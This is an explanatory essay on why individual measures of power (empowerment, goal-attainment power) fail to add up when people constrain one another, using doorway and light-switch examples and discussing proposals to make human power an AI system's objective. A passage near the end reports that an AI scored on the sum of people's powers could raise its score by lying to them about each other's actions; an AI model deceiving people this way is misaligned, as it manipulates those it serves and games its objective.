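# Why individual powers do not add up when people can constrain one another

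## What does it mean to measure and add up people's power?

Philosophers, political scientists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to put a number on a person's power, meaning roughly how much that person can bring about. Adding these numbers to measure a group's power is problematic when people can get in each other's way. Suppose Ruth and Omar are on the same side of a doorway wide enough for one. Each can go through if the other stands aside, but they cannot both go through at once. Each seems to have the power to pass, so adding would count two such powers, even though only one of them can pass at any moment. Whether the pair has the power of two people, of one, or something in between depends partly on what we assume each person will do when we measure the other's power.

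### Power to, power over and game forms

Writers on power have used the word in two senses. *Power to* is an ability to bring something about, and *power over* is an ability to change what another person does or can do. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, finds both in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined power as a person's means to obtain some future good. Eleven years earlier, he had written that one man's power hinders another's, so power is only the excess of one over the other, and "equall powers opposed destroye one another". Ruth and Omar both have power at the doorway under the *Leviathan* definition, but under the earlier one, two equally strong people shoving towards the same gap have none.

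Theorists still disagree about how power to relates to power over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists some who treat power over as one kind of power to, the capacity to impose one's will on others, and some who think it a mistake to combine the two. Pansardi (2011) argues in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* that they are two aspects of a single concept, because power to is itself a matter of social relations. The doorway example supports her view, since Ruth can pass only as long as Omar stands aside. But power to is the easier starting point for adding up power, because one can count the outcomes a person can bring about. Power over then appears when one person's choice widens or narrows the range of outcomes another can bring about.

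Counting needs a description of the situation, and game theorists have one in the *game form*: who the people are, what each of them can do, and which outcome follows from each combination of actions. What anybody wants does not come into it. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, introduced the idea, as a game without utilities attached to its outcomes, on the way to a theorem about strategic voting. It suits the study of power because Ruth can go through the door whether or not she would like to. The doorway as a game form looks like this:

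| | Omar waits | Omar steps forward |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth waits** | nobody passes | Omar passes |
| **Ruth steps forward** | Ruth passes | they jam, nobody passes |

Miller's *Power in Game Forms* (2007) defines power as the capacity of an actor, alone or with others, to bring about or preclude outcomes. The table shows why the definition needs both verbs. If Ruth steps forward, she prevents Omar from passing, but Omar decides whether she passes. If she waits, she gives up her own chance to pass, and Omar decides whether he passes. Acting alone, she can prevent an outcome but cannot guarantee one, and the same is true of Omar. Acting together, they can guarantee any of the three outcomes.

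### Empowerment

Miller's definitions separate the outcomes a person can secure from those they cannot, but they do not quantify the person's power. Two measures from work on artificial agents quantify it in bits.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed the older measure in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted a general measure of how much control an agent has, whatever its body or task. They pointed out that counting available actions doesn't work, because different actions can have the same result. Ten switches wired to one lamp give no more control over the lamp than one switch.

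The measure is based on *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reveals, on average, about another. Suppose Ruth sets a light switch up or down with equal probability, and the lamp is on whenever the switch is up and off whenever it is down. To someone who doesn't know the switch's position, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, an uncertainty of one bit. Knowing the position removes that uncertainty. Mutual information is the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains, so here it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If someone cuts the wire and the lamp goes on and off at random, knowing the switch's position doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

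This quantity depends on Ruth's habits as well as on the wiring. If she never touches the switch, the lamp never changes and carries no information about her actions, even though the switch works. Klyubin and colleagues therefore took the maximum over all the ways she might choose her actions, which engineers call channel capacity, and named it *empowerment*. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that empowerment is high when the later states are varied and the action taken makes them predictable.

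In the original version, the "later state" is only what the agent's own sensors detect. A neurosurgeon may know that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore describe empowerment as measuring both control and the ability to sense that control. Counting only what the agent senses makes no difference when people can see the whole outcome, as with a lamp in a room.

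### Goal-attainment power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed a different measure. Empowerment, they object, has no clear reading in terms of people getting what they are after. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of goals a person might have, where a goal is simply some condition of the world. For each goal they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if she had it. Leaving aside a discount they apply for delay, that probability is C. The person's individual power I combines the probabilities for all the goals:

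I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₖ²)

If Ruth can attain any one of k goals for certain, every C equals 1, the sum is k, and her power is log₂ k bits. Two such goals give her 1 bit, and eight give her 3. Inverting the formula converts any number of bits into an effective number of goals, so someone with 3 bits is as powerful as someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain, however she got those bits.

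If a coin toss decides whether the lamp goes on or off, whatever Ruth does, the goals "on" and "off" each have probability ½. The squares of these probabilities add up to ¼ + ¼ = ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so her power is −1 bit. If the lamp were stuck on, the probabilities would be 1 and 0 and her power would be 0 bits, even though she is equally helpless in both cases.

The difference comes from squaring, without which the coin toss would also score 0. Heitzig and Potham derive from their axioms that the exponent must exceed 1, chiefly because they want reliable control to count for more than unreliable control. They choose exactly 2 for symmetry. The stuck lamp scores 0 because it leaves nothing for Ruth or chance to decide, and they want a situation decided entirely by chance to score as far below 0 as one decided entirely by a person scores above it. With k possible outcomes, the score should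 be −log₂ k if chance picks among them with equal probability and log₂ k if a person picks, which requires an exponent of 2. This choice looks more like a convention than a discovery, and a reader who rejects it can keep most of the framework. The negative score also depends on counting only future outcomes. The full theory requires that some goal already holds in the present state, and that goal has C = 1, so I can never fall below zero.

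With outcomes counted in that way, the two measures compare as follows:

| Ruth's situation | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp stuck on | 0 | 0 |
| Working switch | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp obeys nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Lamp on or off at random | 0 | −1 |
| Choice of which of two coins to toss | 1 | 0 |

The last row adapts an example from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). The two coins have four different faces between them. Anyone who sees the face that lands knows which coin Ruth tossed, so her choice conveys one bit of information, which is her empowerment. But she can't count on getting the face she wants, because her chance of getting it is only ½. Squaring that chance gives ¼, and adding this up over the four faces gives 1. Her goal-attainment power is the logarithm of 1,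 which is 0.

Empowerment and C also differ in how they treat human error. Empowerment is calculated as if people used their actions as well as anyone could, while C is based on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a diner is nine times as likely to order the dish she wants as any other given dish. In the model that Heitzig and Potham use for this case, her chance of getting the dish she wants from a menu of k dishes is 9/(k + 8). Her power is 0.70 bits with two dishes, peaks at 1.34 bits with eight, and falls to 1.17 bits with sixteen. Her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3 to 4 over the same three menus.

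### When the sum is right

A measure of power is *additive* when a group's power equals the sum of its members' powers. Checking this requires a value for the group's power, and the natural candidate is joint power, the range of outcomes the members could bring about if they chose their actions together.

Suppose Ruth is in one room with a dimmer that has eight settings, and Omar is in another with a plain on-off switch. Ruth has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power and Omar has log₂ 2 = 1. Together they can produce 8 × 2 = 16 patterns of light, which gives them log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the sum of their individual powers. Adding the numbers of options would give 10 instead of 16, because options in separate rooms multiply. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition.

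The same holds when outcomes are uncertain. If the rooms are independent, the chance that Ruth and Omar both attain their goals is the product of their separate chances. Squaring that product and summing over every pairing of her goals with his gives Ruth's sum times Omar's sum, and the logarithm of this total is her power plus his. Heitzig and Potham require this additivity for one person facing two unconnected situations, which is why their formula must use a logarithm. The algebra is the same for two people. Negative powers also add. If a coin toss governs Omar's lamp, his power is −1, and the pair has sixteen patterns, each attainable with probability ½. Sixteen times ¼ is 4, so their joint power is 2 bits, which is Ruth's 3 plus Omar's −1. Empowerment also adds across separate rooms, because the capacity of two independent channels used side by side is the sum of their capacities.

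Measuring and adding up power works for the rooms because nothing Ruth does changes what Omar can achieve, and every setting of hers can be combined with every setting of his. Neither is true of the doorway. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, note that the single-agent formula for empowerment does not extend directly to agents who interact. In their version, everyone else's actions enter as interference that reduces what each agent can do. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that interacting with an agent whose behaviour one cannot predict lowers one's own empowerment, so simulated agents that maximise empowerment learn to keep away from one another.

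### Why anyone wants a total

People want a single number for everyone's power so that they can make comparisons. One could instead list each person's power, but lists are hard to compare when some entries go up and others go down.

Some of the comparisons are between societies, or between a society and what it might become. Liberal feminists such as Susan Moller Okin have counted power among the goods that a society divides unequally between women and men, which suggests that it can be added up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iris Marion Young replied that power is a relation, not a kind of stuff, and that it can be widely dispersed in a society where domination is still pervasive. Measures built on a game form avoid part of her objection, because they work out each person's range from the whole pattern of who can do what. The rest of her objection still applies, because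 the sum of those ranges doesn't show who was holding back whom.

The question is easier to handle for institutions. Voting rules and constitutions are game forms, as Miller points out, so a reform replaces one game form with another. He shows that some changes make certain groups more powerful at nobody's expense, while others make them more powerful at the expense of everyone outside the group. In the doorway example, adding a second door would be the first kind of change, and a rule that Ruth always goes first would be the second. A good method of adding up power should distinguish between these two kinds of change.

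AI has created the newest need to add up people's power. To choose among actions that open options for some people and close them for others, an AI system needs a rule for combining those effects. Heitzig and Potham propose making human power itself the system's objective. They argue that people's actual goals change and are hard to infer, whereas a system could work with a model of what people could achieve given any goal they might have. Their rule for a whole population gives extra weight to those with the least power instead of taking a plain sum. A theorist who combines people's powers wrongly gets a wrong number, but an AI system with that number as its objective would act to increase it.

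## Why do individual powers fail to add up?

Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a switch for the same staircase light, and flipping either switch changes the light. If Omar leaves his switch alone, Ruth can choose whether the light is on or off, which gives her 1 bit of power. If he flips his switch at random, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever she does, so she has 0 bits. The same is true of Omar. Adding their powers therefore gives either 2 bits or 0, but together they can choose between the light's two states, so they have 1 bit. The sum of 2 counts the same influence over the light twice, while the sum of 0 leaves it out because each person's random flips hide the effect of the other's choice.

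### The two-sided inequality

Both errors follow from a general result about mutual information. Call Ruth's action A₁, Omar's action A₂ and the resulting state of the world S. Suppose each of them picks an action with fixed probabilities and without regard to what the other picks. The result relates these quantities:

- I(A₁;S), how much Ruth's action reveals about the outcome to someone who doesn't know what Omar did;
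- I(A₁;S | A₂), how much her action reveals to someone who already knows what Omar did;
- I(A₁,A₂;S), how much the two actions reveal together.

For any two people who act independently,

I(A₁;S) + I(A₂;S) ≤ I(A₁,A₂;S) ≤ I(A₁;S | A₂) + I(A₂;S | A₁)

The proof rests on the chain rule for mutual information, which lets one learn the two actions in turn. Start with what Ruth's action reveals, then add whatever Omar's reveals on top of it:

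(1) I(A₁,A₂;S) = I(A₁;S) + I(A₂;S | A₁)

Now use the chain rule again, this time asking how much Ruth's action and the outcome reveal about Omar's action:

I(A₂;A₁,S) = I(A₂;A₁) + I(A₂;S | A₁)

Because the actions are independent, I(A₂;A₁) is zero. And someone who knows both A₁ and S knows at least as much about A₂ as someone who knows only S. So

(2) I(A₂;S | A₁) ≥ I(A₂;S)

Substituting (2) into (1) gives the left half of the inequality. Swapping A₁ and A₂ in (2) gives I(A₁;S) ≤ I(A₁;S | A₂), and substituting that into (1) gives the right half. *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory* (El Gamal and Kim, 2010) states the right half for two transmitters that share a receiver.

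For two people, the joint figure lies exactly halfway between the sums. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, calls the gap synergy. When the actions are independent, it equals I(A₁;A₂ | S), which is how much one person's action reveals about the other's once the outcome is known. On the staircase it is one bit, because anyone who sees the light and Ruth's switch can work out the position of Omar's.

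The inequality can reverse when people's actions are not independent. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a light, and Omar copies whatever Ruth does. Each person's action reveals 1 bit, and the two together also reveal 1 bit, because it is the same bit. Someone who already knows what one of them did learns nothing new from the other's action. The individual figures therefore add up to 2 bits when the other person's action is unknown and 0 bits when it is known, while the joint figure is 1 bit.

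### Four ways to wire a light

In the table, Ruth and Omar each toss a fair coin to set their switches. All the figures are in bits.

| Wiring | Sum, other's action unknown | Joint | Sum, other's action known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate lights, one each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One light, either switch flips it | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One light, on only when both switches are on | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| One light, only Ruth's switch is connected | 1 | 1 | 1 |

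With separate lights, Omar's switch makes no difference to what Ruth's reveals, so it doesn't matter whether anyone knows its position.

The light that needs both switches is a milder case than the staircase. If Ruth's switch is off, the light is off, and if hers is on, the light depends on Omar's. Someone who knows nothing about Omar's switch therefore learns 0.31 bits about the light from hers. For someone who knows the position of Omar's switch, hers gives a full bit when his is on and nothing when his is off, an average of half a bit. In the language of voting theory, she is pivotal half the time. The light is on only one time in four, so its state carries 0.81 bits.

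When Ruth has sole control, both sums are correct. But they would also be correct if an electrician disconnected her switch and connected Omar's, because her loss would cancel his gain and every figure in the row would stay at 1.

Suppose the electrician instead leaves Ruth's switch connected and adds Omar's, so that her sole control becomes the staircase arrangement. Together, they can do the same things with the light as before. Yet the sum of their individual powers rises from 1 to 2 if each person's power is measured with the other's action known, and falls from 1 to 0 if it is measured with that action unknown. Someone trying to maximise total power would therefore install the second switch under the first measure and remove it under the second.

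The same arithmetic applies to the doorway. If Ruth and Omar each toss a coin to decide whether to wait or step forward, nobody passes half the time and each of them passes a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Learning only what Ruth did leaves two equally likely outcomes, or 1 bit, so it removes half a bit. For someone who already knows what Omar did, learning Ruth's action settles the outcome and removes 1 bit. The same holds for Omar, so the pair's total is 1 bit if each person is measured alone, 2 bits if each is measured with the other's action known, and 1.5 bits if they are measured together.

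### More than two people

The proof extends to any number of people who act independently. The chain rule splits the joint information into one term per person, which measures how much that person's action reveals once the actions of those earlier in the list are known. Each term is at least the amount the action reveals when no other actions are known, and at most the amount it reveals when all the others are known.

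With more people, the sum of individual powers can be much further from their joint power. Suppose a corridor has one light and n switches, any of which flips the light, and each person controls one switch. If each person knows the positions of the other switches, each has 1 bit of power over the light, so the sum is n bits. If the others set their switches by tossing coins, each person has no power over the light, and the sum is 0. The joint power is 1 bit however many switches there are.

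The corridor is an extreme case because one unknown switch hides the influence of all the others. Suppose instead that ten people each toss a coin to decide whether to raise a hand, and the outcome is the number of hands up. Their individual influences add up to 0.76 bits when the others' actions are unknown and 10 bits when they are known, while the group's joint influence is 2.71 bits. Each person still has some visible influence on the count, but the 10-bit sum overstates the group's influence almost fourfold.

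Changing the measure of power doesn't remove the problem. On the staircase, if Omar acts on a coin toss, the lamp goes on or off at random whatever Ruth does, so her goal-attainment power is −1 bit (counting only future outcomes). Omar's power is also −1 bit if Ruth acts on a coin toss, so their powers sum to −2 bits. If each can count on the other to leave the switch alone, their powers sum to 2 bits. Acting together, they can attain either goal for certain, so their joint power is 1 bit.

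### Many senders, one receiver

Information theorists met this problem long before anyone applied it to power. In a *multiple-access channel*, several senders transmit to one receiver, and the signal that arrives depends on what all of them sent. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) describes it as one of the first communication problems with several users that anyone studied, and Ahlswede and Liao solved it in the early 1970s. Read "sender" as "person" and "received signal" as "state of the world", and it becomes a model of people acting on a shared world. (Shah and colleagues use the related interference channel, in which each agent has its own receiver.)

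Ahlswede and Liao describe the joint limits on several senders with a *capacity region*, the set of all combinations of rates at which their messages can get through at the same time. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* illustrates it with two people who each send a weak or a strong pulse of light to a detector that registers only the total brightness. The receiver can identify two weak pulses or two strong ones, but can't tell who sent which when there is one of each. Either person can send 1 bit per pulse, but their combined rate can't exceed 1.5 bits for each pair of pulses.

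The doorway problem also has four combinations of actions, two of which (both wait, both step forward) lead to the same outcome. Relabelling Omar's actions turns one problem into the other, so the same capacity region applies at the doorway. Ruth and Omar can't both exercise their full 1 bit, but either can if the other exercises only half a bit, and splits between those two extremes are also possible.

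A region is more informative than a total because it separates the powers people can exercise together from those they can exercise only one at a time. It also shows why there is no obvious way to divide the joint figure between people. The chain rule divides it, but the shares depend on the order in which people enter the calculation, and nothing about the wiring favours either order. In the doorway, the first person gets half a bit and the second gets one bit. On the staircase, the first person gets nothing and the second gets the whole joint figure.

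### When people choose their own probabilities

The inequality compares quantities calculated with the same fixed probabilities. But empowerment is a maximum, and the probabilities that achieve it for one person may not be the right ones for calculating another person's.

The left half of the inequality can fail for this reason. On the staircase, suppose we calculate Ruth's empowerment with Omar's switch at rest, and Omar's with Ruth's switch at rest. Each gets 1 bit, though neither calculation gives either person information about the other's action beyond the usual habits. The sum is 2 bits, but the pair's joint power is only 1 bit. The two calculations are incompatible because the first assumes that Ruth can use her switch while Omar's stays at rest, and the second assumes the reverse.

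The right half still holds in a weaker form. El Gamal and Kim define a sender's maximum individual rate by fixing the other sender's input at whatever value helps most. Averaged over Omar's possible actions, Ruth's action can't reveal more than it does under the most helpful of them. So the sum of the maximum individual rates is at least what two independent people can achieve together, though it may be much more. With the light that needs both switches, Omar helps Ruth most by leaving his on, which gives her 1 bit, and she can do the same for him. The sum is 2 bits, not the 1.00 in the table.

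The joint column also depends on the probabilities. Ruth and Omar can turn that light on or off at will, so their joint power is 1 bit, but setting the switches by fair coin flips gives only 0.81, because the light is then off three-quarters of the time. If each switch is on about 71% of the time, the light is on half the time, and the row becomes 0.77, 1.00 and 1.23. With ten switches that must all be on, fair coin flips would light the lamp once in 1,024 tries, and the joint figure would be about 0.01 bits even though the group fully controls the lamp.

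### What coordination adds

So far, two people acting together have never had more than the larger of the two sums. They can have more if they coordinate. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) studies this by treating two agents as the senders in a multiple-access channel, with the next state of the environment as the received signal. It compares the most information the agents can send when they act independently with the most they can send when they may correlate their actions.

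Coordination can't lower this maximum, since coordinated agents can always act independently. If Ruth and Omar arrange for exactly one of them to step forward at the doorway two times in three, instead of half the time, the three outcomes become equally likely and the joint figure rises from 1.5 to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the amount of coordination to cap the gain, but the gain here is 0.085 bits and the two actions share only 0.082 bits of information. They had no firm explanation for the discrepancy.

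They also proved a result about where the gain comes from. Suppose Ruth and Omar coordinate by watching a traffic light. For any given colour they choose independently, so they can do no better than independent people, and averaging over the colours doesn't change that. Coordination therefore adds nothing to their maximum once one subtracts what one can already learn about the outcome from the light. It seems that some of the pair's apparent power would belong to anyone who controlled the light.

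For some devices coordination matters much more. One example is a light that obeys the switches when they agree and goes on or off at random when they don't. Independent people can get at most half a bit through it, while people who coordinate always agree and get 1 bit. Each person's maximum individual rate is only 0.32 bits, even when the other person is as helpful as possible, so the individual powers sum to 0.64 bits, less than the joint power. A plain sum can be too high or too low, so always scaling it down won't correct it.

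Capdepuy and colleagues sampled devices with two actions per person and four outcomes from a grid of about 1.5 million, and found that coordination never more than doubled the maximum. Searches with other numbers of actions turned up no exceptions, so doubling might be the limit.

The conjecture is false as a general rule, as a larger device shows. Ruth and Omar each have a dial numbered 1 to 64, and a display shows their number if the dials match and a random number if they don't. Together they can make it show any of the 64 numbers, which is 6 bits. Acting independently, they can convey at most 2.07 bits, however many numbers the dials have. Whether the dials matched accounts for at most 1 bit. The number they matched on adds at most 1.07 bits, because people who spread their choices over many numbers seldom match. Six is nearly three times 2.07, and bigger dials would widen the gap without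 limit. The conjecture may still hold for devices with two actions per person, the case for which Capdepuy stated it.

*On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) supports a similar conclusion. The maximum combined capacity of independent senders is hard to calculate, and nobody expects a generally efficient method for doing so at fine precision. Researchers therefore often drop the requirement of independence, but the paper shows that the resulting figure can be too high by an arbitrary amount. Anyone who measures a group's power this way assumes, perhaps without meaning to, that its members coordinate perfectly.

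Capdepuy and colleagues also studied two agents on a line of tiles who can't share a tile. Each may step left, step right or stay put. With two empty tiles between them, they can't collide in one move, and their combined maximum is 3.17 bits whether they coordinate or not, exactly twice the log₂ 3 that each has alone. With one empty tile between them, the maximum is 2.92 bits if they act independently and 3 if they coordinate. When they stand side by side, it drops to 2.5 and 2.58 bits, respectively. These figures are for a single move from a known starting position by agents who see everything. Capdepuy and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their results carry over to more complex situations.

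If the agents can't choose to stay put, the maximum is 2 bits at every distance, 1 for each agent. The powers add up even when the agents are side by side and one can block the other, because a collision leaves them in positions that no other pair of moves produces. The collision is therefore as informative as any other outcome. An agent that tries to step right and bumps into its neighbour still conveys its full bit, even though it hasn't moved.

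## What are other people assumed to do?

Whether Ruth can get through the doorway depends on what Omar does, so calculating her power requires an assumption about his behaviour. The staircase calculations used two assumptions. Ruth had 1 bit of power over the light if the other switch stayed at rest, and 0 bits if it was set by coin toss. Researchers have used at least five other assumptions.

### Seven Omars at one doorway

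Suppose Ruth has two possible goals, to pass and not to pass. She can always attain the second by waiting, so its C is 1. If she wants to pass, she steps forward and succeeds with probability w, the chance that Omar waits. Her goal-attainment power is then log₂(1 + w²).

If Omar always waits, w is 1 and Ruth has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If he steps forward half the time, she has log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. If he always blocks her, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If they have agreed to take turns, each has 1 bit during their own turn and 0 during the other's. Empowerment gives the same figures if the only outcome that counts is whether Ruth passes. The match at 0.32 bits is a coincidence, because the two measures differ if Omar steps forward one time in ten. Her goal-attainment power is then 0.86 bits and her empowerment is 0.76.

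| Assumption about Omar | Ruth's power (bits) | Who assumes something similar |
|---|---|---|
| He stays passive and waits | 1 | Shah and colleagues, when their agents choose a move |
| He acts at random, on a coin toss | 0.32 | Researchers who put a randomly moving bystander beside an AI assistant |
| He pursues his own goals, half of which take him through the door | 0.32 | Heitzig and Potham |
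| He follows a norm of taking turns | 1 in her turn, 0 in his | Heitzig and Potham, for habits and expectations |
| He plays his part in an equilibrium | 1, 0.32 or 0 | Shah and colleagues, when they measure empowerment |
| He does his worst and blocks her whenever she wants to pass | 0 | Miller, for what a person can guarantee alone |
| He helps and steps aside whenever she wants to pass | 1 | El Gamal and Kim, for a sender's maximum rate |

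The turn-taking rule also makes the powers add up. Over two turns, Ruth and Omar can each decide whether to pass, so each has 1 bit of power (ignoring any discount for delay). Their joint power is 2 bits, the sum of their individual powers, because together they can bring about four results in which neither passes, only Ruth does, only Omar does, or both do. The rule separates them in time, much as walls separated them when each had a room.

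### Others who stand still, obstruct or help

Treating other people as passive is convenient because it requires no theory of what they want, but it exaggerates what people can do in a crowded place. Suppose a hundred people stand at a door wide enough for one. If we measure each person's power as if the other ninety-nine will wait, each has 1 bit, the choice to pass or not, and the total is 100 bits. Together they can choose only who passes next, if anyone, which is 101 outcomes, or 6.7 bits.

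Assuming that other people are passive can also make someone look weaker than they are. Ruth has no power over the light that needs both switches if Omar's switch is off by default and he is assumed to leave it there. Someone also has to decide what counts as doing nothing, which isn't always obvious. For example, a driver who does nothing at a bend keeps going straight instead of following the road.

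Assuming the worst of others avoids having to predict them. Whatever Ruth can attain against a hostile Omar, she can attain against anyone, which is a good reason to use the assumption for rights and safeguards. But when people share a world, the assumption leaves very little that any of them can guarantee. On the staircase, if Omar moves last and knows what Ruth wants, he can defeat both "on" and "off". Both of her probabilities are zero, so her goal-attainment power is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity (counting only future outcomes). The same calculation makes Omar equally powerless, although together they fully control the light. Even if neither can see the other's switch, Ruth can guarantee at best a half chance of each goal, by tossing a coin, which gives her −1 bit.

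The worst case also combines behaviours that no single person could show at once. Omar keeps the light off when Ruth wants it on and keeps it on when she wants it off, so the calculation assumes a different opponent for each of her goals. Assuming such an opponent makes sense in a contest where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but most people on a staircase have no interest in thwarting each other.

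If Omar is helpful, the opposite problem arises, because the calculation credits Ruth with what he contributes. What counts as help depends on the measure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares the two measures for one person and one robot, holding the robot's behaviour fixed in both. In its example, the person has four possible goals and a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. The robot decides which of these respond to her.

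The robot gives her more empowerment when it makes her goals unreachable than when it makes them attainable. If it lets only the switches respond, she can flip one of the seven or none at each of three steps. That gives her 8 × 8 × 8 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but she can't attain any of her goals. If it lets only the goals respond, she can attain any one of them at any of the three steps, or none at all. That gives her only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits of empowerment, but she is certain to attain whichever goal she chooses, so she has 2 bits of goal-attainment power.

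### People with goals of their own

Heitzig and Potham treat other people as having goals that the AI system doesn't know. For each goal Ruth might have, they calculate her chance of attaining it by averaging everyone else's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. This fits the rest of their proposal, since a system that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals has no grounds for assuming that Omar has a particular one.

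If Omar is as likely to want to pass as not, he steps forward half the time, and Ruth has 0.32 bits of power. She would have 0 bits if he were known to want to pass and 1 bit if he were known not to, so averaging her power over the two cases would give 0.5 bits. Averaging his behaviour first gives less because squaring her chance of passing lowers her power when she relies on someone unpredictable.

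The answer also depends on how one lists Omar's goals. If only one of his ten equally weighted goals takes him through the door, Ruth's power rises to 0.86 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the measure, because one can split some goals into many more versions than others. In their 2025 version, they also draw each person's goal independently, with every goal equally likely. But real goals often coincide, as when a fire alarm rings and everyone wants to leave through the door. Averaging over everything people might want would then overstate each person's power to leave when they most need to.

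The 2025 version makes some room for norms by assuming that people follow habits part of the time and otherwise weigh their options, with some mistakes. Suppose an AI system is driving on a road where the norm is to keep right. It models most drivers as expecting others to keep right, so it predicts that they will keep right themselves, and it does the same because collisions would reduce people's power. If it meets a single driver with no such habit, it can commit to either side, but if the driver has the habit, committing to the right is better.

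This still leaves the central problem of shared power largely open. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how people influence one another's power, and they recommend studying it with both game theory and evidence about how people actually behave.

### What people believe about one another

Ruth decides what to attempt based on what she expects Omar to do, but her success depends on what he actually does. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham therefore use a person's beliefs about others to predict how she will act, and then use everyone else's predicted behaviour to calculate how often she will succeed.

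The gap between the two can be large. Suppose Ruth is sure that Omar will step forward, but he will actually wait. She thinks she won't pass whatever she does, so neither of her goals gives her a reason to prefer one action, and she tosses a coin. She then passes half the time, whether or not she wants to. Her power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If Omar tells her that he will wait, and she believes him, her power rises to 1 bit.

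Beliefs about the AI system get special treatment. In the 2025 version, people plan as if the system will take the worst action that it hasn't ruled out by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this to give the system a reason to make commitments, and not because it is realistic. In their example, the system can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons:

- If the system commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person can get either task for certain, so she has 1 bit.
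- If it simply does A, she has no choice to make, and her power is 0 bits.
- If it secretly plans to respond to the buttons, she fears the worst from both and presses one at random. She gets the task she wants half the time, so her power is −1 bit.

The secret plan and the commitment can produce the same responses to the buttons, so the 2-bit difference between them comes entirely from what the person knows. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham drop the worst-case rule and assume only that people think any action the system hasn't ruled out is possible. They prove that, with one perfectly rational person, a system that fully maximises their measure still does at least as well by committing to its best plan.

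However, true beliefs don't always give people the most power. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, two people each have a single goal and can either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds three times in four. If only one cooperates, the defector always succeeds and the cooperator succeeds one time in three. If both defect, each succeeds one time in six. Each person therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.

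When both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. Their powers are log₂ 1 = 0 and log₂ ⅑ = −3.17 bits. But if the AI system convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has log₂(9/16) = −0.83 bits. The sum rises from −3.17 to −1.66 because the system has deceived them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about others and what others do. Without such a penalty, a system scored on the sum of people's powers can do better by lying to them.

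### Agents who interfere with one another

Shah and colleagues assume an equilibrium instead of modelling beliefs. Their method, in which an agent's own actions are the signal and everyone else's are interference, has five steps:

1. Work out where the system would go if nobody acted, and how a small push by each agent would change each agent's later state.
2. Choose what each agent senses, such as its own angle or direction.
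3. Give each agent a limited budget of effort, and spread it over the possible pushes so that they carry as much information as possible past the noise. Engineers call this *water-filling*, because the effort goes where the noise is lowest, as water collects in the low parts of an uneven basin.
4. Repeat this for each agent in turn, counting the others' latest pushes as noise, until nobody's spread changes much. This is *iterative water-filling*. If it settles, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own spread.
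5. Calculate each agent's empowerment at that equilibrium.

In the simplest case, with one kind of push, an agent's empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise). If the signal has strength 3 and the sensor noise has strength 1, that is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. If another agent adds interference of strength 2, the total noise rises to 3 and the empowerment falls to ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Two such agents have a total of 1 bit at equilibrium, but 2 bits if we measure each while the other is passive.

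The pushes in the equilibrium are hypothetical. They only measure how much each agent could control if the others used their whole budget of effort, and they don't forecast what the agents will do. When an agent chooses a real move, it instead assumes that everyone else does nothing, and picks the move that most increases its empowerment at the next moment.

Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could twist only its own hinge and sense only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position together. Each then had high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent has. The sum of the two agents' empowerment could be higher in either arrangement, depending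 on how much the weaker agent keeps when the other dominates.

They then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it couldn't have got there alone. Yet the calculation of its empowerment still treats its partner's possible actions as interference, and the partner's help appears only in the better position the left-hand agent reaches.

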